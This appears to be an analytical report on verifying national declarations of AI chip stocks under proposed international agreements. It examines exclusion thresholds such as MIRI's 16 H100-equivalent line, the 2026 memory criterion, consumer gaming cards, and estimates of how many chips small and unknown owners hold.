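# Small, Scattered and Consumer-Grade AI Chips: Can a National Declaration of Chip Stocks Be Shown to Be Complete?

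## Why small holdings are the hardest part of a chip declaration to confirm

A baseline declaration is a state's initial statement, under an international agreement, of the AI chips on its territory or under its control. AI chips, or accelerators, are processors that do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. To train the most capable AI models, that is, to set their internal parameters from data, developers run thousands of these chips together for weeks or months. Several research groups have drafted agreements that would cap the size of such training runs, and most of the drafts rely on controlling the hardware.

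The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, gives the usual reasons for starting with hardware. Chips are physical objects, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms. Large sites are visible, computing capacity is measurable, and one company, Taiwan's TSMC, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips. The Board lists the total number of AI chips in use among the things states could verify. A cap on training needs an inventory of those chips from the start, because without one the other parties would not know which machines to watch and could not tell new purchases from existing stock.

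The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. It would give each state 120 days to hand over a register of its "covered chip clusters", meaning every set of chips above 16 H100-equivalents (a unit explained below). The register would list the chips' location, type, quantity, serial numbers where they exist and connections to each other, and each state would update it at least every 90 days. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes a standing version of the same idea, in which owners register their chips and the chips' locations with a central regulator, and the entry is updated with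 each sale.

Arms control treaties have used similar inventories. Parties to the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty listed their capital ships by tonnage, and the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the locations of their declared strategic arms under the 1991 START I treaty. But battleships and missile silos are few and large, while sixteen H100 chips, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, fit in two servers.

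### Correctness and completeness

A declaration can be incorrect or incomplete. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), describes the task as checking that declarations are "correct and complete", where complete means that nothing is missing.

Suppose a state declares 30 sites holding 400,000 chips. Inspectors can visit all 30, count the chips and compare serial numbers with the register. If everything matches, what the declaration lists is correct. But inspectors would get the same result whether there were no undeclared sites or several hundred. Evidence that the declaration is complete has to come from a cross-check against an independent source, such as a manufacturer's sales records, that would look different if an undeclared site existed.

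Nuclear inspectors learned over several decades how hard it is to confirm that a declaration is complete. States with comprehensive safeguards agreements report their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose staff began by checking that the initial report was correct. In 1991 the agency uncovered a covert weapons programme in Iraq. Its Board reaffirmed in 1995 that safeguards should verify both correctness and completeness, according to a safeguards booklet from the US Department of Energy (2021). The IAEA has said that inspectors cannot effectively verify completeness without a high level of cooperation from the state. It treats places that inspectors do not visit because the quantities of material are small as a separate case, and small holdings of chips pose a similar difficulty.

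Showing that a declaration is complete takes longer than confirming what it lists. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that for 2024 the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 states. For 61 others, it could conclude this only for declared material, because it was still evaluating whether undeclared material existed. Both groups had accepted an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more locations. The agency is not accusing the 61 states of hiding material.

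*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) gives a rough estimate of how many chips remain untraced, using data from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace much of this, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. The large facilities that Epoch has catalogued individually house 15% of the total. These figures exclude gaming cards.

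Scher and colleagues distinguish between the task of a national government, which has to find every cluster within its borders, and that of other states, which need confidence that the government has not overlooked or hidden any. For a large data centre the two tasks are nearly the same, since foreign intelligence services probably know about the site already. But a government may not know about a cabinet of servers in a minor firm, in which case other states would be trying to confirm something that the government cannot confirm itself.

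### Units of computing capacity

The proposals repeatedly use four measures. One is FLOP, or floating-point operations, which measures the size of a training run by the amount of arithmetic it involves. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre chip, can perform 990 trillion operations per second (FLOP/s) at 16-bit precision, which uses 16 binary digits for each number. At top speed, one H100 would need about 96 years to match the computation in DeepSeek-V3's training run, and longer in practice because chips rarely sustain that speed.

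An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing capacity equal to that of one H100. A site with 1,000 chips, each half as fast as an H100, holds 500 H100-equivalents.

Total processing performance (TPP), the measure used in US export rules, multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the bit length of its numbers. An H100 scores 990 × 16, or 15,840. A chip that performs 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers scores the same. An inspector can use TPP to add up different kinds of chips. For example, forty cards with a TPP of 4,000 each total 160,000, or about 10 H100-equivalents. TPP leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that memory matters for training but consider speed more important, so they use H100-equivalents as their main measure.

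### Three kinds of small holding

A small holding is a stock of accelerators below, or barely above, the size that an owner must declare. Small holdings belong to quite different kinds of owners.

Small clusters are groups of tens to hundreds of data-centre chips in one place, typically at an AI start-up, a research institute or a modest cloud provider. Their owners run existing models for customers, adapt models to a particular task, or do scientific computing. There are probably thousands of these owners. An estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite gives 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide above 0.1 megawatts, roughly the draw of 100 H100-equivalents, though it includes data centres without AI chips. Sales are fairly well documented, because the chips usually reach the buyer through a server maker that keeps sales records, such as Dell, Supermicro or Lenovo.

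Dispersed stocks are holdings of a few chips each at many small firms and universities, typically used for a laboratory's own experiments and idle for part of the week. Each holding may be too small to matter alone, but the total is significant. Dispersed stocks have more owners than small clusters do, and the records are spread across many separate purchasing offices. Scher and colleagues expect national authorities to obtain data on academic purchases readily. They are more worried about repair shops, informal resale and smuggling, where sales records no longer show who owns a chip. Under their draft, states need only make reasonable efforts to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent of "loose" chips, meaning those outside any cluster. They do not expect many such chips to remain unaccounted for after states have catalogued the clusters, but they give no count to support this.

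Consumer-grade accelerators are gaming and workstation cards that belong to households, design studios and small offices. They have far more owners than the other groups, and shops often have no lasting record of who bought a card. People use the cards for games, video editing and engineering drawings, so an owner may not know that the card is relevant to an AI agreement. Under the MIRI draft, a card's purpose would not exempt it, because the definition of an AI chip can extend to hardware that people could effectively repurpose for AI. The size limit, however, leaves out nearly all private owners.

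Researchers have mostly set consumer cards aside. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude them and leave open whether such cards could support a violation. Baker and colleagues consider only uses of thousands of high-end chips, partly because checking smaller uses could mean intruding on consumer hardware. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be morally undesirable to try. None of the three bases its position on measurements of what many consumer cards could do together.

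### How detectability falls with size

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into keeping monitored chips within the rules, tracking newly made chips, and finding undeclared chips. They argue that finding undeclared chips is the first of these to become unworkable as the clusters that matter get smaller. Inspectors can monitor a known chip in a cluster of any size, but undeclared chips are harder to detect in smaller clusters.

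Scher and colleagues present the same idea as a ladder in their notes to the article on chip consolidation. The table shows the ladder alongside their deadlines for registering clusters, counted from when the agreement enters into force. The last column lists the physical signs that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, though the power figure for the largest site is scaled up from theirs.

| Size of site (H100-equivalents) | How hard to find | Deadline for registering | Power draw and outward signs |
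|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | Day 1 | About 100 MW; difficult to conceal |
| 10,000 | Likely also relatively easy | Day 1 | About 10 MW; cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers |
| 1,000 | Unclear | Day 10 | About 1 MW; air-cooled chillers of an ordinary commercial type |
| 100 | Possibly quite difficult below this size | Day 100 | About 0.1 MW; fits in a 12-metre container |
| 16 | Likely to be challenging | Year 2 | No estimate |

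The second column is the authors' judgement. They ran no search and give no detection rates. The physical reasoning in the last column supports the general trend that smaller sites are harder to detect. Chips turn electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat distinguishes a data centre from other buildings. A site of 10,000 H100-equivalents fits on about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling equipment that is rare on a building of that size. Only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the chillers resemble those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. At 100, the site can use packaged air-conditioning units of a kind found on 43% of US commercial buildings, and its electricity use does not stand out among millions of mid-size commercial customers.

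In one small test reported by Koopmanschap and Barten, Joshua Clymer's program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four misses are weak evidence, and Koopmanschap and Barten concede that their figure of 10,000 rests on this single open analysis. Intelligence agencies may do better, but deliberate concealment would make facilities harder to find, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not think anyone could fully rule out a hidden facility of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents.

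The deadlines look optimistic compared with the ladder. Scher and colleagues want states to locate every cluster above 1,000 H100-equivalents by day 10, although they say it is unclear how easily sites of that size can be found. The deadline is conceivable because a government can compel reports, read sales records, interview technicians and enter buildings. Foreign inspectors can do these things only as far as the host state cooperates, so although the timetable is a fair guide to what a willing government could do, it is a poor guide to what rival states could confirm.

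The same paper predicts that most chips will enter the register quickly and most clusters slowly. The prediction comes from fitting a Pareto distribution, in which a few members are very large and a great many are small, to data on AI supercomputers. If the distribution also holds for small clusters, they have a minor share of the computing power but account for most of the work of completing the declaration.

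### Two ways an exclusion can fail

Drafters respond by setting an exclusion threshold, a size below which an owner need not declare a holding. Scher and colleagues chose theirs partly because lower limits looked increasingly infeasible to enforce. They cite as a precedent the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect.

An exclusion for small holdings can fail when an owner omits a holding above the threshold, whether deliberately or by mistake. Three university departments might each own a server with eight H100s, well below the threshold. If the servers are in the same building, the MIRI definition counts the 24 chips together and the university has to declare them. An honest administrator could easily miss that. Inspectors who find an omission still have to decide what it means. Baker and colleagues list one such question, whether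 a government is behind a company's violation, among the broader challenges of verification.

The exclusion also fails if many permitted holdings work together. Every owner can be within the size limit and the declaration can be complete, yet someone can link the machines over the internet to train one model, a practice known as decentralized training. A hundred holdings of 16 H100-equivalents would total 1,600, enough to fall under the day-10 deadline if they were on one site. Scher and colleagues would bar owners from combining or networking exempt chips into a larger cluster, or rotating them among sites to defeat monitoring, and would count chips networked to perform a task together as a single cluster. Enforcing the ban on networking requires detecting connections between machines, which an inventory of buildings and serial numbers does not record.

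Other researchers allow for pooling in their assumptions. Baker and colleagues count chips at many locations as one large cluster if a single entity controls them. They also point out that small violations at declared sites and elsewhere could add up to a large one, and suggest a safety margin, such as setting each threshold at half the level of real concern. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues assume that training across scattered data centres will lose little efficiency, and conclude that verification has to reach small data centres as well as large ones. They describe this assumption as deliberately pessimistic, so that their proposals would still work if it came true.

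Better detection would help with omitted holdings but do little about pooled ones, which require a lower threshold or some way of observing what the chips are doing. Both problems get worse over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability has fallen about threefold each year. At that rate, the size of cluster worth monitoring would shrink 27-fold in three years. They warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually come within the dangerous range unless states also restricted research into more efficient methods.

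## Where proposals draw the line, and the arithmetic behind it

Scher and colleagues set their exclusion threshold at 16 H100-equivalents, a TPP of 253,440, and show their calculation, which depends on separate limits on training runs. Under their draft, anyone may train a model using up to 10²² FLOP without telling the authorities. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must report the plan beforehand, give access to the code and data, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Larger runs are illegal. Post-training, which includes any further training of a model that existed before the agreement, has a lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP.

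Inspectors do not routinely visit exempt holdings, so the limit on chips has to prevent prohibited runs there, as approval does elsewhere, by making them too slow to be worth attempting.

### From chips to training time

At 8-bit precision an H100 runs at twice its 16-bit speed, so sixteen of them can reach about 3.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so Scher and colleagues assume that the cluster sustains half its top speed, about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s or 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP a day. At this rate the cluster needs 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring begins, and about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, where the prohibition begins.

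Scher and colleagues call these assumptions realistic but optimistic, so a real cluster would probably be slower. At 16-bit precision both times double, to about two weeks and four years. Their rule counts either the 16-bit equivalent or the number of operations actually performed, whichever is higher, so an 8-bit operation counts as a full FLOP and using lower precision doesn't reduce a run's total.

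They conclude that someone with undeclared chips could feasibly reach the lower limit but would find the upper one "somewhat impractical". MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* adds that a run of 730 days would be longer than any before it and might be detected. A patient owner with 16 chips could still finish it, though using methods that would be two years old by the end.

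The calculation offers less protection against post-training, which has a ceiling of 10²³ FLOP. By mid-2025, according to Scher and colleagues, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and had released the parameters of many of them for anyone to download. The draft accepts that people will keep using these models but tries to stop them from making large modifications. Someone who starts with one of these models could reach the legal limit for modifying it in 73 days on the same exempt cluster.

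The 16-chip line can be no better founded than the training limits, because training time scales in proportion to computation. An exempt cluster could produce a dangerous model in 73 days if the danger began at 10²³ FLOP, but would need 20 years if it began at 10²⁵. MIRI admits that nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model requires, and describes its choice of 10²⁴ as a gamble that this is not enough to train a superintelligence with the algorithms and data that exist before the agreement. The figure is slightly below the training computation of near-frontier models such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴). MIRI did not consider these models dangerous in the relevant sense, so the limit includes a deliberate margin.

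### Cost, hobbyists and the conditions on exempt chips

Scher and colleagues point to the difficulty of enforcing a lower limit and to the effect on ordinary people. Few individuals can spend $500,000 on computer hardware, and keeping a few old games consoles would not put anyone over the limit. Even a limit of 16 would be hard to enforce. MIRI concedes that a cluster of that size "unfortunately probably isn't reliably monitorable" and says it gave ease of monitoring little weight when setting the training limits.

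Exempt chips remain subject to the bans on networking and rotation and to the monitoring of sales above one H100-equivalent, and their owners may not use them for prohibited training. A government may not split a cluster to bring its parts below the line, so a firm with 24 chips in one building when the agreement began could not avoid registration by dividing them between two offices. Broken chips count as working until the agreement's technical body certifies their destruction.

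A laboratory with 16 H100s has no duty to register them, but one with 17 must keep them in a declared facility that is open to inspection. It also needs the technical body's approval for any transfer, normally with at least 14 days' notice, and may have to move the machines to a larger data centre and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues do not regard remote use as especially onerous, since customers of cloud providers already work this way. But the abrupt change in duties gives owners a reason to stay just below the line. Many would then lawfully hold 14 or 16 chips, and an inspector would find it hard to tell which of those holdings had always been that size.

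### What the line means in gaming cards

The threshold's measure, TPP, applies to any processor, so the limit can be converted into a number of consumer cards. A powerful gaming card has a TPP of roughly 5,000, so 51 of them would exceed the limit of 253,440. NVIDIA's published figures imply a TPP of about 5,285 for the RTX 4090, its fastest gaming card of 2022, and about 6,700 for its 2025 successor, the RTX 5090, so it takes 48 of the older card or 38 of the newer one to exceed the limit.

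Cost is a much weaker safeguard for these cards. NVIDIA launched the RTX 5090 at $1,999, so 38 of them would cost about $76,000, not counting the computers to hold them. That is less than a sixth of the price of 16 H100s. Buyers have often paid well above the launch price, but an animation studio or a large internet café could still spend this much as part of its normal business.

Whether such a business would have to declare its cards depends on what counts as an AI chip. Scher and colleagues define AI chips as specialised circuits designed primarily for AI computation, which seems to exclude gaming cards, but they also include graphics processors by name and hardware that people can repurpose. In their notes, they see no clear line between AI chips and others, and would rely on total computing capacity instead. The agreement requires monitoring if chips could be configured to train or run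 AI models and together exceed the threshold, so on that reading gaming cards count. A contributor to the draft similarly expected, in an online discussion, that the controls would cover NVIDIA's desktop cards marketed for AI, but held this view weakly and preferred to leave the definition to the technical body.

The definition of a cluster produces some odd results. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between their host machines total more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work on a task together. An internet café with 60 high-end gaming computers meets the first condition even if the computers never work together, and a retailer with 51 boxed cards in its stockroom might too. The rule on sales has a similar problem, since four cards of 5,000 TPP exceed one H100-equivalent, and a small design office might buy that many in an afternoon.

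Scher and colleagues chose 25 gigabits per second because it is faster than internet connections outside data centres, so ordinary people would not break the rule. That protects a household whose computers are connected to the internet, but not the café, whose machines fall under the rule because they are in the same building. The drafters leave a more precise definition of AI chips to an annex, where an exemption for machines in everyday use as desktop computers would be an obvious addition. But that exemption would depend on what the cards are being used for, which a count of hardware does not show.

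The draft may also treat gaming cards differently at the factory. Scher and colleagues would identify newly made AI chips by looking for a lot of high-bandwidth memory, a fast and expensive kind of memory stacked beside the processor, and for specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. Gaming cards have the matrix circuits but use a cheaper type of memory, so monitoring built around high-bandwidth memory would miss new gaming cards, even though they would count towards a cluster once someone had collected enough of them.

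### The memory limit added in 2026

The original threshold measured only speed. In April 2026, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* announced a second criterion, based on accelerator memory. A set of chips is a covered cluster if it exceeds either the speed threshold or the memory of 16 H100s, which is 1,280 gigabytes (GB).

The change responds to decentralized training, which the draft already prohibited without a reliable way to enforce the ban. MIRI points out that if an inspector finds one site below the line, its owner can deny any connection with the others. Scher and colleagues had assumed that ordinary internet connections were too slow for training, but MIRI became less confident of this after later reviewing published experiments.

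MIRI is concerned about training in which each site works on a different part of the data and periodically shares its results. The chips at each site must hold the model's parameters and the other values that training requires in memory, so a cap on memory per site limits the size of the model, which a cap on speed alone does not do. MIRI concludes that adding the memory cap makes a violation more expensive and forces it to involve more sites, so there is more to detect. That conclusion comes from a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to scales nobody has attempted, and the full report was still forthcoming in April 2026.

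The table applies both limits to some common processors, using the manufacturer's specifications. The last two columns show how many of each processor it takes to exceed each limit.

| Processor | Typical use | Approximate TPP | Memory | Number to exceed speed limit | Number to exceed memory limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Data centre | 15,840 | 80 GB | 17 | 17 |
| H200 | Data centre | 15,840 | 141 GB | 17 | 10 |
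| A100 (80 GB version) | Data centre | 5,000 | 80 GB | 51 | 17 |
| RTX 4090 | Gaming | 5,285 | 24 GB | 48 | 54 |
| RTX 5090 | Gaming | 6,700 | 32 GB | 38 | 41 |

Forty cards with 32 GB each have exactly 1,280 GB, which is the memory limit, so a 41st card would exceed it. If each card has a TPP of 5,000, the new criterion would lower the threshold from 51 cards to 41. The new criterion makes no difference for either gaming card in the table, because both reach the speed limit first.

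The effect on data-centre chips is much larger. The A100 is an older chip with about a third of the H100's speed and the same amount of memory. A university department with three eight-chip A100 servers in one building has a combined TPP of about 120,000, less than half the speed limit, but 1,920 GB of memory. It would not have to register under the original rule but would under the amended one. The amendment therefore increases the number of owners a government has to find, mostly among the small clusters and dispersed stocks that are already hardest to count.

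The revised definition refers to "accelerator memory", which would include the memory on any graphics card, but MIRI's explanation refers to high-bandwidth memory, which gaming cards do not have. Under the first reading, a room of older gaming cards could become a covered cluster if they had enough memory in total. Under the second, their memory could not make them a covered cluster, however many there were, although the speed limit would still apply.

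### The case for a lower line and for a higher one

Scher and colleagues think the technical body might have to lower the threshold, for example to 8 H100-equivalents. A standard server holds eight H100s, so the lower threshold would exempt an owner with one server and cover an owner with two. On the same assumptions as before, 8 chips would need about five months to reach the post-training ceiling and about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The lower threshold would also add smaller and less conspicuous sites to the register, when the drafters already doubt that they can find the small sites the current threshold covers.

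Some readers thought a line of 16 chips was too strict. In an online reply to the proposal, one argued for about 64. The reader reasoned that the largest training runs of the time, put at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, had not caused a catastrophe, and that 16 H100s at 16-bit precision and half speed would take 1,981 years to match one of them, far longer than any plausible ban. If the aim is instead to keep frontier models about 50 years out of reach, and better algorithms reduce the computation tenfold, a cluster of 64 chips meets it.

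A reply defending the draft pointed out that it forbids runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a limit 500 times lower than the commenter's benchmark, and that training at 8-bit precision doubles the speed. Most of the disagreement is about the limit. Both sides regard the large models of the time as not yet catastrophic. The commenter would therefore allow runs up to the same scale, whereas MIRI argues that a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff ahead should brake without waiting to find out how far away it is. An owner of 64 chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in six months and the post-training ceiling in 18 days, so the draft's training limits would have little practical force at exempt sites.

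The tenfold allowance for better algorithms is also hard to defend. If algorithms improve threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues assume, they would use it up in just over two years. The commenter's case needs a ban on algorithmic research that works almost perfectly for decades, and the draft needs this too, to a lesser degree.

Other rules and proposals set much higher lines because they had different purposes. Baker and colleagues leave out anything smaller than thousands of high-end chips, and suggest that a practical scheme might start even higher, at hundreds of thousands, because frontier development was approaching that scale by early 2025. One reason they give for avoiding small holdings is that inspectors often rely on random samples and approximate measurements, so a small violation can fall within the margin of error. They acknowledge that leaving out small users has a drawback,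 since a frontier model might be dangerous even when run on a small scale.

The US government came closest to putting such a line into law with Executive Order 14110, signed by President Biden in October 2023. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) calls it the first living example of a compute threshold, meaning a rule that depends on an amount of computation. The order asked companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Owners also had to disclose the location and computing power of any cluster in a single data centre with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second and internal links faster than 100 gigabits per second. At 16-bit precision, that maximum equals about 100,000 H100s, some 6,300 times the MIRI threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

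The two rules differ in scale, but the ratio between the chip line and the training line is similar in each. A cluster exactly at the order's reporting line, running at half speed, would need 12 to 23 days to complete a 10²⁶ run, depending on the precision used to count its capacity. The comparable figure in the MIRI draft is 7.3 days. Under both rules, an owner just below the chip line can cross the lower training line within weeks, so both depend on the developer reporting the run. The order also covered only companies that were unlikely to go unnoticed, and would have given the government no information about small holdings.

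The US Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a set of export controls that the Commerce Department issued in January 2025, dealt with small buyers more directly by exempting small orders. Most foreign buyers could receive chips with a combined TPP of up to 26.9 million per calendar year without an export licence. That is about 1,700 H100s, or 106 times the MIRI line. The White House expected the overwhelming majority of chip orders to qualify, particularly those from universities, medical institutions and research organisations. The department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, just before companies had to start complying with most of it.

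An exemption for orders applies to what a buyer receives in a year, whereas a declaration covers everything an owner holds. A buyer who used the full allowance for three years would have had over 5,000 H100s without needing a licence. Exempt orders also did not count towards the ceilings the export rule placed on many countries, so their total was unlimited. Nuclear safeguards do cap the total amount of material that a state can have exempted. The MIRI draft limits each holding but, like the export rule, sets no national limit on exempt chips.

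The table puts these lines on a common scale. The last column uses the draft's assumptions of 8-bit precision and half speed.

| Proposal or rule | Size in H100-equivalents | Gaming cards at 5,000 TPP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower line mentioned by Scher and colleagues | 8 | 25 | 4 years |
| MIRI draft | 16 | 51 | 2 years |
| Online reply | 64 | 203 | 6 months |
| Small orders under the 2025 export rule, per buyer per year | 1,700 | 5,400 | 7 days |
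| Baker and colleagues, taking "thousands" as 2,000 | 2,000 | 6,300 | 6 days |
| Executive Order 14110 | 100,000 | 320,000 | 3 hours |

### How better algorithms erode a fixed line

A threshold in chips or in FLOP is a substitute for the real concern, how capable a model someone could produce, and better training methods weaken the link between the two. The threefold annual improvement that Scher and colleagues assume comes from Ho and colleagues' *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), which estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved roughly every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The 95% interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to annual improvements of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold.

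Small differences in the rate compound quickly. The next table shows how many H100-equivalents would give an owner the capability that 16 provide at the outset, if nothing else changed.

| Annual improvement | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Gaming cards of 5,000 TPP after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold (slow end) | 8.8 | 4.9 | 2.7 | 8 or 9 |
| 3-fold (used in the draft) | 5.3 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 2 |
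| 5.3-fold (fast end) | 3.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | One-third of a card |

At the slow end of the estimates, a threshold that still protected against the same models after three years would have to be low enough to cover small workshops and enthusiasts. At the fast end, it would have to cover a single gaming computer. MIRI believes that the recent trend is much faster than threefold a year, based on an analysis that it had not yet published when it explained its thresholds. If it is right, the bottom row may be the better guide. However, Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, and nobody has shown that the computing needed for dangerous abilities falls at the same rate.

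The choice between 8, 16 and 64 chips looks less important than this uncertainty. At threefold a year, halving the line from 16 chips to 8 offsets less than eight months of progress, and lowering it from 64 to 8 offsets less than two years.

Some of the erosion would happen before an agreement existed. MIRI imagined the draft taking effect one to two years after it wrote the explanation. At threefold a year, a 10²⁴ FLOP run would by then be equivalent to a run of 3 to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the earlier methods. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B fall within that range. MIRI deliberately set the limit below those models, but it would then permit models of about their quality, and an exempt cluster could train one in two years.

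Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, by itself reduced the necessary computation 7.2-fold, or about two years of ordinary progress. Another discovery of that size would let about two chips do the work of 16. Scher and colleagues worry that such a jump could come with little warning, whereas a steady decline in the computation needed would give governments time to adjust.

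The draft responds by restricting research that would make general-purpose AI more capable and by maintaining a list of permitted training methods for runs above 10²² FLOP. Inspectors can compare a declared run with the list, but they do not visit exempt sites, and MIRI acknowledges that unmonitored chips would remain a problem. The research restrictions are therefore hardest to enforce at exempt sites, which is where the exclusion threshold most depends on them.

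The alternative is to lower the threshold as methods improve. The head of the technical body could reduce the size of a covered cluster immediately if delay posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approved it, and either country could veto it. Each reduction would turn lawful, unregistered holdings into undeclared ones, and the government would have to find owners who had never had to report anything. Moving from 16 to 8 would bring in people with two servers, and moving to 2 would bring in those with a few gaming cards. The baseline declaration would have to begin again each time, with a larger population and worse records.

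As consumer hardware improves, the line may have to rise to spare ordinary owners, even though better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Baker and colleagues decline to define a large cluster in terms of today's leading chips, because today's industrial computing power may be consumer-grade in a few years. An RTX 5090 already has about two-fifths of an H100's TPP. If a gaming card matches an H100 in a few years, a limit of 16 H100-equivalents will cover any room with 17 good gaming computers.

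## Counts and estimates of the computing power in small and consumer holdings

Nobody has counted the accelerators that would fall below an exclusion threshold. Researchers have estimated how many data-centre chips companies have sold and how many of those the largest firms own, and the remainder belongs to everyone else. These estimates exclude gaming cards, so the computing power of those cards has to be estimated separately and much more roughly.

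### The world stock of data-centre chips

According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the world had about 15.7 million H100-equivalents of AI chips in December 2025, counting those designed by NVIDIA, Google and Amazon. The largest sites held around 300,000, less than 2% of the total.

Later figures are higher. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives about 20 million H100-equivalents for all chips sold by the end of 2025, while Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 17.1 million. In November 2026 the Russian technology site ixbt.com reported, in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), Epoch's finding that the combined 8-bit speed of all AI chips ever sold grew 2.6-fold from mid-2025 to mid-2026. Epoch's earlier figures imply a total of about 12 million by mid-2025, which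 would make the mid-2026 total about 31 million. Both inputs are rounded, so this estimate could easily be off by two or three million.

The largest sites have grown at a similar pace. Epoch estimates that the Stargate campus at Abilene, Texas, had about 510,000 H100-equivalents in March 2026, still around 2% of the world stock. New chips also arrive so quickly that any total is out of date within months. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which produces Google's chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026.

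Chip companies rarely publish unit sales, so Epoch estimates them from revenue. For NVIDIA, it splits each quarter's AI chip revenue among the models on sale and divides each share by an estimated price. It treats Google's chips in a similar way, starting from Broadcom's revenue. You, Somala and Edelman (2025) explain in *AI Chip Sales Documentation* that the evidence for other designers is thinner. They estimate Amazon's stock from two large campuses that hold about 1.3 million of its Trainium2 chips. Several clues suggest that this is about half of those in use, which gives a total of 2 to 3 million. For Huawei, they rely on outside analysts, most of whom thought it had shipped 400,000 to 450,000 of its main AI chip in 2024, though the *Financial Times* reported 200,000.

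Most estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* have a 90% interval of about a factor of 1.5 in either direction. Epoch is most confident in its estimates for NVIDIA, whose chips make up most of the total.

The count also starts only in 2022 for NVIDIA and later for other companies, covers just the five largest chip designers, and does not subtract retired chips.

A sold chip may not be running yet. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, Epoch estimates that about 16 million were operating if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. The other 4 to 8 million were in transit, at server makers or waiting for a building with power. NVIDIA also held $21 billion of inventory, which Epoch does not count. A baseline declaration would have to include uninstalled chips, which draw no power and give off no heat. At the end of 2025, these chips probably had more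 total computing power than all the holdings that Epoch could not assign to a known owner.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI calculates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. They are often called hyperscalers because of the size of their data centres. Google had about a quarter of the world total and Meta roughly a tenth. The table combines the five companies' share with Epoch's separate estimates for smaller owners and the remainder that Koopmanschap and Barten reported.

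| Owner, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Five hyperscalers | 14.3 million | 71% |
| CoreWeave, a cloud company specialising in AI | 0.85 million | 4% |
| xAI, a model developer now part of SpaceX | 0.55 million | 3% |
| Chinese companies, through official channels | 1.1 million | Just over 5% |
| Everyone else | 3.4 million | 17% |

The first three rows add up to 15.7 million. This matches Epoch's December 2025 world total only by coincidence, because the table divides a later, larger total of 20.2 million.

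The hyperscalers' share has risen from 63% in early 2024, but holdings elsewhere have also grown. Epoch estimates that the world stock tripled during 2025, which implies that the stock outside the five firms grew from between 2 and 2.5 million H100-equivalents to nearly 6 million. A government preparing a declaration would therefore have more of these chips to account for, even though they make up a smaller share of the total.

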